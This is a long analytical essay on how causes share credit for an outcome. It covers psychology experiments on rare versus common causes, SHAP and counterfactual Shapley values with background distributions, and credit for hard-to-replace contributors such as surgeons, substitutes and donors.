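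These results don't fit inverse-prior weights, because the ratings changed most at probabilities near 1, where the inverse hardly changes. The inverse falls from 10 to 5 as a probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but only from 1.11 to 1 as it rises from 0.9 to 1.

As long as blue was certain and green was not, green's rarity had no detectable effect. If people treat a near-certain factor such as oxygen like a certain one, they may rate striking the match highly because it isn't guaranteed, and care little whether its prior probability is 0.01 or 0.5. The sampling formula is consistent with this, since it gives C a strength of 1 for any P(C) when P(A) is 1, but it doesn't explain the sudden jumps.

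In a second experiment with 1,013 people, either ball was enough to win and Joe drew both. As predicted, people rated the green ball lower when it was rarer. But they also rated it slightly higher when the blue ball was rarer, which neither the formula nor earlier studies had suggested.

Morris and colleagues compared several formulas with the average ratings. In the conjunction, the sampling formula had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, as did a simpler measure of how much learning that C occurred raises the probability of E. A version of Halpern and Hitchcock's theory that Morris and colleagues adapted to give numbers did worse. In the disjunction, the simpler measure wrongly favours rare causes, and the sampling formula did best, with a correlation of 0.64.

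### When the rarest cause doesn't win

With only two causes, it is hard to tell whether people respond to rarity itself or to something that usually goes with it. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, separated the two with larger games. In their theory, people also imagine alternatives, but they judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those alternatives. The alternatives stay close to what happened because each factor keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise takes a value drawn according to its usual odds. An s of 0.73 fit their experiments best. At that value, striking the match has a correlation of almost 1 with the flame, while oxygen has a correlation of about 0.03.

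In one game, a player draws a ball from each of three urns, with chances of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 of getting a coloured one, and needs at least two coloured balls to win. All three balls are coloured. On average, 275 participants rated the 0.5 draw highest as a cause of the win, at 6.57 out of 9, followed by the 0.05 draw at 5.67 and the 0.95 draw at 5.20. The theory's explanation is that the 0.05 draw usually fails and the 0.95 draw usually succeeds, so the result usually depends on the 0.5 draw. The Shapley value instead gives each draw a third of the credit.

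For another 267 participants, the game had the same rules, but the player failed to draw a coloured ball from the common urn and won with coloured balls from the other two. Both successful draws were now necessary, and the rare one scored higher, at 7.44 against 6.42.

The next game produced an even clearer exception. To win, a player needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball. The orange urn yielded an orange ball 95% of the time, and the two purple urns yielded a purple ball 90% and 5% of the time. When all three draws succeeded, people rated the orange ball 7.44, the common purple ball 6.17 and the rare purple ball 4.11, so ratings rose with the probability of the draw. When the common purple draw failed, making the rare one necessary, people rated the rare purple ball 7.57 and the orange ball 6.95. The two versions had 545 participants in total.

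The ordinary Shapley value does fairly well with the first version. The orange ball completes the win unless it comes first in the ordering, so it gets two thirds, and each purple ball gets one sixth. Multiplying these shares by inverse priors would put the rare purple ball far ahead, at about 3.3 against 0.7 for the orange ball, which is a worse result for anyone who wants credit to follow ordinary causal judgement. The equal split between the purple balls doesn't match people's ratings either, because people favoured the common one.

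Researchers haven't settled which calculation people make. The correlation theory fitted the three-urn results better, while the sampling model fitted the orange and purple game slightly better. In a smaller, 37-person study by Quillien and Lucas, people rated rare draws as more causal than common ones, although none of the draws was necessary. The correlation theory predicts this, but the sampling model predicts the reverse.

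In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) repeated the first three-urn game and analyzed data from 356 participants. The middle draw again got the highest rating, and ratings of the rare and common draws did not differ significantly. The team didn't preregister the study, and it isn't a fully independent check because one of the original researchers took part, but the pattern seems to hold up.

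Konuk and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of draws. People rated the pair of middle and common draws above the pair of middle and rare draws, even though they had rated the common and rare draws about equally on their own. Adding or averaging the ratings of single draws can't produce this difference. This is another reason to doubt that people divide a fixed amount of credit when they judge causes.

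### A difference in contribution, or in what is worth mentioning?

Striking and oxygen are equally causes in the case of the match that actually lit, since removing either would have prevented the flame. The sampling model also treats them equally in this case, because it assigns both a necessity of 1. Any reason to rank striking above oxygen comes from other situations.

Those other situations still contain a real causal difference. Suppose there are a million matches with the usual probabilities, and that striking and oxygen vary independently. About 9,990 of the matches light. Another 989,010 have oxygen but are not struck, so striking alone would light them. Only ten are struck but lack oxygen, and the remaining 990 lack both. Given this population, it is a fact about the world that far more unlit matches lack only a strike than lack only oxygen.

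Newsworthiness therefore doesn't fully explain why people mention the striking. If it did, a rare cause should also stand out when another cause would have been enough, but people rate it lower in that case. Quillien and Lucas suggest that picking out a cause lets people identify factors that would produce the same outcome in similar situations, which helps them predict and intervene. Oxygen is a poor example of such a factor because it is nearly always present without a fire.

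But none of this shows that the striking contributed more to this particular flame. Quillien and Lucas note that someone could know everything about how a fire started and still have no view on whether the lightning or the oxygen was more of a cause. The experiments also give a reason not to treat people's ratings as measurements of contribution. If the ratings measured contribution, changing the rules on office stationery would change how much the professor's pen contributed to the shortage. Icard and colleagues also cite a study in which people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia gave opposing answers about what someone's actions had caused, and it is hard to believe that each action's contribution depended on who was answering.

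Mill and Lewis have the better case on the question of how much each factor contributed. Hart and Honoré are still right that people choose causes in a principled way. The striking explains why this match lit when most matches don't, but both factors could still have contributed equally to the flame.

Cubefox could reply that credit should follow this kind of explanation anyway, because it is more useful to know. That is reasonable, but it requires choosing which other matches to include in the comparison. Among matches that have all been struck, oxygen is the only one of the two factors that varies, so it would fully explain why some lit and others didn't.

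## Do SHAP explanations ignore how common each feature is?

SHAP explanations can account for how common each feature is, depending on the baseline. The Shapley formula contains no probabilities, but SHAP applies it to a value function that an analyst builds from a model and a baseline, which can include them. If absent features take their values from a background distribution, as they normally do for tabular data, SHAP gives striking the match nearly all the credit for lighting it. If every absent feature takes a single "off" value, which is common for images and text, striking and oxygen still get half the credit each.

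### An outcome that needs both features

Suppose a model outputs 1 if somebody strikes a match and oxygen is present, and 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, both features are present, so the output is 1.

With a fixed baseline that has neither striking nor oxygen, only the full coalition produces an output of 1. This is the same all-or-nothing game as before, so each feature has a SHAP value of 0.5.

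With a background distribution, absent features vary. Suppose feature 1 is present in a share p₁ of the reference inputs and feature 2 in a share p₂, independently of each other. The value of a coalition is the model's average output when the coalition's features are present and the others vary:

- v(none) = p₁p₂
- v(1) = p₂
- v(2) = p₁
- v(both) = 1

Feature 1 adds p₂ − p₁p₂ if it joins first and 1 − p₁ if it joins second. The average of the two is

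φ(1) = ½ (1 − p₁)(1 + p₂)

and swapping the labels gives φ(2) = ½ (1 − p₂)(1 + p₁). For the match, p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.999, so striking gets about 0.9895 and oxygen about 0.0005. These add up to 0.99 rather than 1 because the model's average output over the reference inputs is already about 0.01.

This calculation keeps all four axioms, including symmetry. The two features are no longer interchangeable, because striking alone brings the average output to 0.999, while oxygen alone brings it to 0.01. Neither feature is a necessary player, since a coalition without it can still have a positive value, so the proof that necessary players get equal credit doesn't apply. Because the background distribution makes v depend on how common each feature is, a critic of the equal split doesn't have to give up symmetry.

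In 2019, Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi saw a violation of symmetry here. They considered a model that adds two inputs, each equal to 1 or 2. In the case being explained, both are 2, but the first is 2 only 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The first then gets a credit of 0.9 and the second 0.1, although the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is intuitive because the value further from its average contributes more to the output's deviation from its average. They add that the value function is asymmetric in this example. Their reply seems right, and it applies equally to the match.

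### How strongly does rarity count?

Subtracting one formula from the other gives φ(1) − φ(2) = p₂ − p₁, the same gap that the sampling model of Icard and colleagues predicts between people's ratings of two necessary causes. This gap depends on the difference between the priors, not their ratio, so SHAP can behave very differently from the inverse-prior weights that Cubefox suggested.

| Prior of feature 1 | Prior of feature 2 | Feature 1's share with SHAP | Feature 1's share with inverse-prior weights |
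|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 74.6% | 98.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 54.5% | 90.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 99.0% |

In the last row, one feature is a hundred times rarer than the other, but they get almost equal credit. SHAP strongly favours the rarer of two necessary features only when the other is common. Someone who thinks a one-in-ten-thousand event deserves far more credit than a one-in-a-hundred event would still object.

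To see why, we can treat each reference input as a fixed baseline of its own. By the additivity axiom, the SHAP value for a background distribution is the average of the values for these separate baselines. For the million matches from the previous section, this gives:

| Reference match | Number | Striking gets | Oxygen gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstruck, with oxygen | 989,010 | 1 | 0 |
| Unstruck, without oxygen | 990 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
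| Struck, without oxygen | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Struck, with oxygen | 9,990 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with an unstruck match in ordinary air, the lit match differs only in being struck, so striking gets all the credit. The credit is split equally only for the 990 reference matches in a million that lack both features, but these supply 495 of the 505 millionths that oxygen receives. If both features were rare, nearly every reference match would lack both, and the credit would be split almost equally.

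The fixed baseline from the start of this section is therefore the special case in which striking and oxygen never occur. But a single baseline can also produce an unequal split. If an analyst picks an unstruck match in ordinary air as the only reference input, striking gets 1 and oxygen gets 0.

The choice of population matters just as much. If the background contains only unlit matches, the shares barely change, except that they now add up to 1. If it contains only struck matches, striking gets nothing and oxygen gets 0.001, which is the whole difference between the model's output for this match and its average output for struck matches. If the analyst draws the reference cases from Hart and Honoré's factory, SHAP gives oxygen nearly all the credit for the fire there.

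### Does the type of average matter?

Rozenfeld notes that the marginal and conditional averages agree when features are uncorrelated, so the results so far hold for both. In practice, striking and oxygen are slightly correlated, because hardly anyone strikes a match in a vacuum. Suppose nobody ever does. The marginal average still gives oxygen about 0.0005. The conditional average takes into account that a struck match always has oxygen, so oxygen adds nothing once striking is known, and its share falls to about 0.000005. Both averages give striking about 0.99.

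Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use a third option, do-SHAP, which other researchers had proposed earlier. They illustrate it with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. The marginal average leaves out the way education can raise seniority. The conditional average includes this effect, but it also lets education change a person's age, which makes no causal sense. In do-SHAP, the analyst considers what would happen if a person's education were set to a given level. Seniority then changes in response, while age stays the same.

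All three versions start from a population average, so they can all reflect how common a feature is. If striking and oxygen neither affect each other nor share a cause, do-SHAP gives the same 0.9895 and 0.0005 as the formula above. The versions differ in how they handle correlated features.

### An outcome that needs only one feature

Now suppose either feature is enough to produce an output of 1, and again both are present. Any non-empty coalition has a value of 1, and the empty coalition has a value of p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. Whichever feature joins first adds the remaining (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets

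φ(1) = φ(2) = ½ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

however different the priors are. For the campfire with two sparks, whose priors were 0.1 and 0.9, each spark gets 0.045. The priors affect how much credit there is to share, but not how the two features share it, whereas people rate the more common of two sufficient causes higher.

The two sparks get equal credit because they are interchangeable in the only reference cases that matter, those with neither spark. If a reference case already has either spark, the outcome is the same and there is nothing to explain. So Cubefox's complaint that the Shapley value ignores differences in probability is correct here, even with a background distribution.

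SHAP also differs from people's judgements for some outcomes between the two extremes. In the three-urn game where all three draws succeeded, people rated the draw with a 50% chance highest, but SHAP gives the highest value to the draw with a 5% chance (0.245, against 0.234 for the 50% draw and 0.020 for the 95% draw).

### Counterfactual Shapley values

Lee and colleagues, causal inference researchers at Columbia University, set out to build a preference for abnormal causes into the Shapley value. They start with an event that has already happened and ask how the outcome would have differed if a set of features had taken the values they have in another case, drawn at random from the population, with everything else about the actual case left alone. They call the average difference the *natural total effect*, and the random draw provides the *natural baseline*. A feature's *counterfactual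 Shapley value* is the amount it adds to the natural total effect when it joins a set, averaged over all the orders in which features can join.

For the match, redrawing only the striking makes the match fail to light 99% of the time, an effect of 0.99. Redrawing only the oxygen has an effect of 0.001, and redrawing both has an effect of 0.99001. Striking adds 0.99 if it is redrawn first and 0.98901 if it is redrawn second, so the averages are again about 0.9895 for striking and 0.0005 for oxygen.

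SHAP and the counterfactual version agree, under the marginal average, whenever the outcome depends only on the listed features and the features don't affect one another. SHAP starts from an average case and adds the actual features one at a time, while the counterfactual version starts from the actual case and removes them. Removing features in one order reverses adding them in the opposite order, so the two methods match once the Shapley value averages over all orders.

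Lee and colleagues use almost the same example, a forest fire that needs both lightning and oxygen. Lightning has a small probability ε, and oxygen has probability 1 − ε. They observe that both are technically causes but that lightning seems a much better one. They don't calculate the values, but with ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.985 to lightning and 0.005 to oxygen.

In another of their examples, a fire starts if there is lightning (probability 0.01) in dry conditions (probability 0.5), or if something else causes it (probability 0.05). Lightning gets 0.705 and dryness 0.240. Lee and colleagues remark that dryness would be a good explanation in a tropical rainforest, where it is rare. But if its probability were 0.001, dryness would get only slightly more than lightning, 0.479 against 0.471, despite being ten times rarer.

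The natural baseline can also depend on what the listener already knows. Lee and colleagues describe a patient with asthma who ends up in hospital after a hard workout. The doctor knows only about the asthma, and the patient's gym partner knows only about the workout. If both were necessary, the asthma has a probability of 1 in the doctor's baseline, so the workout gets all the credit. The gym partner's baseline gives the opposite result. Choosing the baseline this way may be sensible for deciding what to tell someone, but not for measuring what the workout contributed.

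### What does causal normality require?

Lee and colleagues turn their idea into a formal requirement called *causal normality*. Imagine two causal models with the same variables, in which a feature has the same effects on the outcome. In the first model, the alternatives that would have lowered the outcome are more probable, so the feature's actual value is more abnormal. Causal normality requires the feature to get more credit in the first model than in the second. (The formal definition in the appendix appears to have the two models the wrong way round, but the discussion around it makes the intention clear.)

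The formula for two necessary features meets this requirement, because φ(1) rises as p₁ falls. But the requirement compares one feature across two models, not two features within the same model, so it doesn't by itself imply that lightning should get more credit than oxygen.

The credit also changes in the wrong direction when either cause is enough. Making one spark rarer raises its credit, as causal normality requires, but people rate a sufficient cause lower when it is rarer. The other spark's credit rises by the same amount. Lee and colleagues motivate the requirement with Kahneman's work on how people explain events, so the mismatch weakens that motivation, though the requirement could be defended on other grounds.

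In an appendix, Lee and colleagues compare existing methods on three requirements:

- *Causal admissibility*: a feature gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with what we observed.
- *Explanatory power*: a feature gets a non-zero value whenever some admissible method would give it one.
- *Causal normality*, as above.

They mark SHAP as failing the first and passing the other two, with an unexplained asterisk on each pass. Causal Shapley values get the same marks. The pass on normality does need a qualification, because SHAP passes with a suitable background distribution but not with a fixed baseline, where the priors have no effect. Integrated gradients, a method that explains a model's output by comparing the input with a single baseline, fails normality in the same comparison.

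So even the researchers who designed a Shapley value to favour abnormal causes don't accuse SHAP of ignoring rarity. They mainly object that it can credit features that made no difference in a particular case. In one of their examples, a flu shot prevents flu in 90% of people, 9% never get flu, and 1% get it with or without the shot. Only a tenth of people have the shot, so the overall flu rate is 82%. Alice has the shot and gets flu. SHAP gives the shot −0.81, because the flu rate is 1% among people who have had it, compared with 82% overall. But Alice must be among the 1% who get flu with or without the shot, so it made no difference to her and its counterfactual Shapley value is zero.

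The SHAP value fairly describes what the shot does for the average person. It is misleading only as an explanation of what happened to Alice, and rarity has little to do with that error.

### Do the image experiments test rarity?

Lee and colleagues compared their method with versions of SHAP that use conditional and interventional averages, on two sets of images. In both experiments they specified how the features arise and affect the images, so they knew the correct causal structure, which they could not have learned from observational data alone.

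The first experiment used Color MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. A digit's hue was strongly related to its value, and higher digits had more saturated colours, so zeros were white. One classifier used the colours, while the other first converted every image to greyscale. Both were nearly perfect on ordinary images. When Lee and colleagues shifted the hues, the first classifier's accuracy fell to 18%, while the second's stayed at 99%.

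A good explanation should therefore give hue no credit for the greyscale classifier's outputs, and none for either classifier's outputs on white zeros. Conditional SHAP gave identical explanations for the two classifiers. Interventional SHAP correctly gave hue no credit for the greyscale classifier's outputs, but gave it some for the colour classifier's outputs on white zeros. Counterfactual Shapley values also gave hue no credit for the greyscale classifier's outputs, and for white zeros the estimated range of hue's credit always included 0.

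The second experiment used CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photos, and classifiers that predicted whether a person's mouth was open. Smiling often opens the mouth, so a classifier can learn to look for smiles instead. Lee and colleagues trained one classifier in the standard way and another on data reweighted so that smiling and an open mouth were unrelated. They explained both classifiers' predictions for a photo of a man smiling with his mouth closed. Both versions of SHAP gave the smile positive credit for both classifiers, while the counterfactual version gave it credit only for the standard one. They also examined 20 photos for each combination of smiling and mouth position. In photos with a smile or an open mouth but not both, the signs of the counterfactual values distinguished the two classifiers, while the signs of the SHAP values generally did not.

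These are useful tests of causal admissibility, but they provide little evidence about rarity. A test of causal normality would change how common a feature is while keeping its effects the same, which neither experiment does. In the photo experiment, for example, smiling had a probability of one half throughout. The experiments also had no human participants. Lee and colleagues checked the explanations against their own expectations, which were reasonable, but this doesn't show whether other people find credit based on rarity more helpful.

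### Which tools use a background distribution?

Most of the common SHAP tools for tabular data take into account how common each feature is. TreeExplainer, the SHAP package's main explainer for tree-based models, uses a background dataset if the analyst supplies one. The developers recommend 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen rows. Otherwise, TreeExplainer uses the number of training examples that reached each leaf.

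In the match example, a tree might first check whether the match was struck and, if it was, check for oxygen. When striking is absent from a coalition, the explainer follows both branches and weights them 99% and 1%, because the training examples split in that proportion. With the usual priors, this gives the same result as the formula above. An analyst who accepts the default settings therefore gets an explanation that takes rarity into account, without having to choose any weights.

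SHAP's KernelExplainer, which works with any model, also replaces absent features with values from a background dataset. This can be the whole training set for small problems, but for larger ones the developers suggest a summary of the data or a single reference value. They also mention a background of all zeros, which would bring back the equal split in the match example. SamplingExplainer is SHAP's alternative for analysts who want a large background set.

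Several other packages work similarly. According to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* guide, users of the Alibi library should fit the explainer to a reference dataset, and shapiq has a tree explainer that compares each case with a background dataset. The R package kernelshap, which ModelOriented distributes, has not required a separate background dataset since August 2024. If the user doesn't supply one, the package randomly samples 200 of the cases to be explained, provided there are enough.

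A random sample of 200 matches can miss very rare alternatives. If oxygen is present 99.9% of the time, there is an 82% chance that every match in the sample has oxygen. Oxygen then adds nothing to the prediction and gets a SHAP value of exactly zero, even though the match could not have lit without it. With 1,000 matches, this still happens about 37% of the time.

Image explanation tools usually hide part of the picture instead of replacing it with content from other pictures. SHAP's image masker can cover a region with a fixed value, blur it, or fill it in by inpainting. The example code in ShapBPT's *Defining the masking function* sets hidden pixels to zero. None of these methods accounts for how often similar content appears in other images. If a classifier needs two parts of an image and scores zero when either is hidden, each part gets half the credit, even if one of them appears in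 almost every picture.

Text tools often do something similar with tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. SHAP's text masker replaces hidden tokens with a mask token that the user can choose. Captum, a library for explaining models built with PyTorch, represents each token as present or absent. Suppose a model flags a customer's message only if it contains both "cancel" and "account", and that 2% of messages contain "cancel" and 98% contain "account". If the analyst deletes words to represent absence, each word gets 0.5. If the analyst instead lets the presence of each word vary as it does across messages, "cancel" gets 0.970 and "account" gets 0.010.

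The equal split isn't guaranteed when tokens are deleted, because a language model may be able to infer a common word from the rest of the sentence. Its output would then hardly change without that word, and the word would get little credit. But this depends on the model, and the explanation method doesn't ensure it.

Other researchers have made the choice of baseline an explicit part of the method. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses a background distribution that depends on both the model and the case being explained, so what counts as rare can change from one case to the next. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies the natural total effect to sequences of actions to work out which actions led to a good result. It lists three possible baselines: random actions, the actions of a fixed reference policy, and the actions that the same policy typically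 takes. It uses the last of these during training.

Suppose an agent must pick up a key and then turn it to open a door. Its policy picks up the key 90% of the time and, independently, turns it 10% of the time. If the baseline is the agent's typical behaviour, picking up the key has a Shapley value of 0.055 and turning it has a value of 0.855. If the baseline instead chooses at random between two options at each step, the actions get equal credit of 0.375 each.

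## Does the surgeon deserve more credit for being harder to replace?

In the operation example, Cubefox attributed the surgeon's greater contribution to probability. But "probability" could mean at least three things, and these meanings can rank the surgeon and the nurse in opposite orders.

Take a hospital with one surgeon, who turns up on 99% of days and has no substitute. The nurse turns up on 90% of days, and when the nurse is away, the hospital finds another one 90% of the time. So the surgeon has a prior probability p of 0.99 and a *replacement probability* r of 0, while the nurse has a p of 0.9 and an r of 0.9. Today both are present and the operation succeeds. The formula from the previous section for two necessary factors, ½ (1 − p₁)(1 + p₂), gives these results:

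| Probability used in the formula | Surgeon | Nurse | Surgeon's credit | Nurse's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This person turns up (p) | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.0095 | 0.0995 |
| Somebody fills the role | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |
| A substitute fills the role if this person is away (r) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With p, the nurse gets about ten times as much credit as the surgeon. With r, the surgeon gets nineteen times as much as the nurse. In the middle row they get the same, because the nurse's role is filled on 99% of days, 90% by the nurse and 9% by a substitute. Cubefox wrote that the surgeon's task was less likely beforehand to be fulfilled. That measure is closest to the middle row, so it wouldn't favour the surgeon in this hospital.

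Each row compares today's operation with a different alternative. The top row uses an ordinary day on which either person may be away and nobody covers for them, so being reliable reduces the surgeon's credit. The middle row uses an ordinary day with cover. The bottom row uses today, but with one or both people removed and the hospital looking for substitutes. Cubefox's example starts with somebody falling ill, so Cubefox seems to have had the bottom row's comparison in mind.

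To get the bottom row, let v(S) be the chance that the operation succeeds if the members of S turn up and the hospital tries to fill the remaining roles:

- v(none) = 0
- v(surgeon) = 0.9
- v(nurse) = 0
- v(both) = 1

The surgeon adds 0.9 when joining first and 1 when joining second, and the nurse adds 0 and 0.1. Averaging each person's two contributions gives the ordinary Shapley value, which still satisfies all its axioms, for a value function that includes the substitutes.

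The match example doesn't show the difference between p and r because both give the striking more credit than the oxygen. Oxygen is common, and if the air around the match head vanished, more would flow in. People rarely strike matches, and if this person hadn't struck this one, probably nobody else would have.

A replacement probability also needs a time limit. A hospital that loses its surgeon an hour before the operation may have no one to call, but with three months' notice it can hire someone. The surgeon's r might then be 0.9, like the nurse's, and each would get 0.095. Those shares total only 0.19 because the operation would have had an 81% chance of going ahead without either of them.

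It also depends on people who took no part in the operation. If every other nurse at the hospital calls in sick, the nurse's r falls from 0.9 to 0, and the surgeon and the nurse get half the credit each. The nurse's share rises tenfold, although the nurse did nothing differently. This makes sense if the hospital wants to know whose absence it should worry about, but it is odd if credit is supposed to measure what each person did in the operating theatre.

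### Adding substitutes as players

Brown, who wrote the explainer that Cubefox was commenting on, suggested a workaround in the same thread, which is to include participants in the ratio in which they exist in reality. If there were twice as many nurses as doctors, for example, the game would have one surgeon and two nurses. A coalition is worth 10 if it contains the surgeon and at least one nurse, so the surgeon gets 6.67 and each nurse gets 1.67.

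The surgeon arrives first in a third of the orders and completes the team in the rest, so the surgeon gets two thirds of the 10. Each nurse completes the team only when the surgeon arrives first and that nurse arrives second, which happens in one of the six orders.

With m nurses, the surgeon arrives first in 1/(m + 1) of the orders and gets m/(m + 1) of the total. The nurses share the remaining 1/(m + 1), so each gets 1/(m(m + 1)). With nine nurses, the surgeon gets 90% and each nurse about 1.1%.

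If the operation needs k of the m nurses, the surgeon completes the team only after at least k nurses have arrived, so the surgeon's share is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). Training a second nurse as a substitute lowers the nurses' combined share from a half to a third. Persuading the hospital that every operation needs both nurses raises it to two thirds. A group that can influence the staffing rules therefore has a reason to argue that more of its members are indispensable.

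Brown thought the workaround would take too much computation for the match because it needs so many extra players. In the ratio of the usual priors, there would be 999 oxygen players and 10 striking players, and the number of coalitions would have 304 digits. But players of the same type are interchangeable, so a coalition's worth depends only on how many of each type it contains. There are 1,000 possible numbers of oxygen players (0 to 999) and 11 of striking players, so a program can evaluate just 11,000 combinations and multiply each result by the number of coalitions with that combination. In general, types with m₁, m₂, … members require (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)… evaluations.

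We can work out the match example by hand. The flame appears once at least one player of each type has joined, so a striking player completes it whenever an oxygen player arrives first. This happens in 999 of every 1,009 orders, so the striking players together get 99.0% of the credit and the oxygen players get 1.0%.

Cubefox's inverse-prior weights give the same 99.0% because, with two necessary conditions, each type's share is proportional to the number of players of the other type. This is equivalent to weighting by the inverse of the prior, so Brown's workaround does exactly what Cubefox asked for, as long as we add up the credit within each type. With three types the match is only approximate. If an operation needs a surgeon, a nurse and an anaesthetist, and the game has one surgeon, two nurses and two anaesthetists, the surgeon gets 53.3% instead of the 50% that inverse weights would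 give.

The workaround does better than inverse weights when either cause is enough. In the campfire example, the two sparks had priors of 0.1 and 0.9, so the game has one rare spark and nine common ones. The first spark to arrive gets all the credit, so on average the rare type gets 10% and the common type 90%, which matches the sampling model.

However, the ratio of players doesn't measure the probability that one of them could be replaced. A hospital with five surgeons and ten nurses has the same ratio as one with a single surgeon and two nurses, so surgeons as a group get two thirds of the credit in both. But only the first hospital could easily replace a surgeon. The ratio also doesn't account for whether the extra nurses are free to replace anyone or are all busy with other patients.

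We can account for availability by averaging over whether a spare nurse is free. Suppose there is one spare, who is free 90% of the time. When the spare is free, the surgeon gets two thirds and each nurse a sixth. When the spare is busy, the surgeon and the nurse on duty get half each. By the additivity axiom, we can average the two cases, which gives the surgeon 0.65, the nurse on duty 0.20 and the spare 0.15. The surgeon's share was 0.95 when we put the same 90% into the value function without adding a player. It is lower here because the spare has to join the team like everyone else, so in many orders the surgeon arrives before any nurse.

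### Credit for people who did nothing

The spare nurse in that example gets 15% of the credit for an operation they took no part in. In Brown's own version, the spare nurse gets as much credit as the nurse who did the work. The symmetry axiom requires this because the two nurses are interchangeable in the value function, which doesn't depend on who actually took part.

Sempere's post on the EA Forum contains a similar case. An organisation has a job opening that would produce 100 units of value, and several equally qualified people apply, all of whom would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two whom it turns down. (For seven applicants Sempere gives the organisation 85.71, but that is the figure for six. With seven it should get 87.5.)

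One commenter found it weird but necessary to credit unsuccessful applicants, because they contribute through competition in the job market. They do make the organisation more likely to fill the post. But that contribution comes before it hires anyone, and once the successful applicant has done a year's work, it seems strange to give the other two as much credit for that work. The commenter suggested that unsuccessful applicants might need a lower weight, since none of them is individually critical.

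Leaving substitutes out of the game can deny everyone credit, as Sempere's example of Newton and Leibniz shows. Each invented calculus at about the same time, so if either had never lived, the world would still have had it, and the counterfactual impact of each is zero. If we treat each man's rival as a certain replacement, neither gets any credit, but if both are players, each gets half. George Bridgewater, whose earlier complaint Cubefox had mentioned, and another commenter replied that such cases show only that we can't add counterfactual impact up across people, not that the measure is faulty. That is true, but anyone who wants to divide the credit for calculus still needs a rule whose shares add up to the whole.

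In another of Sempere's cases, the Against Malaria Foundation pays $1 million for bednets. If it had paid nothing, the British government's aid department would have paid $500,000, money it couldn't usefully spend on anything else. If both count as players, the foundation gets $750,000 of the credit and the department gets $250,000, even though it bought no nets. If the department is treated as part of the background, the foundation gets $500,000 and nobody gets the rest. A donor choosing between charities should probably use the $500,000 figure, because that is the difference the foundation's money made.

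Using the Shapley value to guide action can even reward people for getting in the way. Suppose paramedics are about to resuscitate someone, and a bystander pushes them aside, does it instead, and injures the patient's spine. Saving the patient has a value of 1, and the injury has a value of −0.3. The bystander alone would have added 1, but adds −0.3 when the paramedics are already there. The average is 0.35, so the bystander gets positive credit for making things worse. This happens because the Shapley value gives half the weight to the order in which the bystander arrives first, even though the paramedics were already there.

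Some effective altruists would avoid this by counting only people whose decisions are still open. They would treat anyone who has committed to an action, or will certainly take it, as part of the background. With the paramedics treated this way, the bystander gets −0.3. Others object that this approach is short-sighted for large funders, who interact repeatedly and adjust their plans to each other's, so few of their commitments are ever really fixed. Both sides can accept the same formula, since they disagree only about who should be a player.

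In a sillier case from the same discussion, a bus driver drives off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and carries everyone to their destination earlier than planned. The early arrival required both the fall and Superman, so the driver gets half the credit.

Neither p nor r solves this problem. Driving off a cliff is very rare, so weighting by rarity would tend to give the driver more credit. The driver's replacement probability is also about zero, because nobody else would have driven the bus off the cliff, even though many people could have. The participants in the discussion suggested counting only agents with similar goals, or those whose decisions could change in response to one's own. They also thought that a driver who knew Superman was free, and drove off the cliff to get there sooner, might deserve half the credit. The driver's knowledge and intentions seem to matter, and neither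 p nor r measures them.

### Can the axioms allow credit for being irreplaceable?

So far, each way of rewarding the surgeon for being hard to replace has changed the game, either by adding substitutes as players or by including them in the value function. A critic might prefer to keep the original game, in which the one surgeon and one nurse are both necessary, and change the rule to take the alternatives into account. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) proved in *It Pays to Brag?* that any such rule must violate at least one of the usual axioms.

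Their subject is intellectual work, where a creator can often reach the same result in several ways. A software engineer can build a feature on an open-source library or write all the code in-house. If the engineer writes the code, should the library's developers get some credit for offering an alternative? In the operation, each available nurse likewise provides a different way to reach the same result.

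In their model, the value function v(S, x) gives what coalition S contributes to the result when the creator takes route x. A credit rule can use all of these values, including those for routes that nobody took, and gives each player a nonnegative credit. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the total for the route actually taken. The null-player axiom now applies only to players who contribute nothing on any route.

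The theorem states that under efficiency and additivity, credit can depend only on the route actually taken. The proof is short:

1. Split v into two games. The first keeps the values for the route taken and sets all others to zero. The second keeps the values for the unused routes and sets those for the route taken to zero.
2. In the second game, the route taken produces nothing, so by efficiency the credits add up to zero. Since no credit can be negative, every player gets zero.
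3. By additivity, a player's credit in v is the sum of that player's credits in the two games. The second game adds nothing, so the unused routes make no difference.

For the operation, adding the symmetry and null-player axioms gives the surgeon and the nurse on duty half the credit each, and the other nurses none. The split is the same whether the hospital could have called on one other nurse or a thousand.

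A critic might object that additivity is too strong. Doron-Arad and Mossel agree that it is harder to defend than the other axioms, so they prove the result for a weaker condition, *submodularity*. Any two games define a third, which gives each coalition and route the higher of their two values, and a fourth, which gives it the lower. Submodularity requires that each player's total credit in the third and fourth games be no greater than their total in the original two. Additivity implies this because the higher and lower values have the same sum as the original ones.

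In the proof, the two games from step 1 are never both above zero for the same coalition and route. Taking the higher of their two values in each case therefore gives v, and taking the lower always gives zero. Submodularity then implies that nobody gets more credit in v than in the game with only the route taken. Since the total credit is the same in both games, nobody gets less either.

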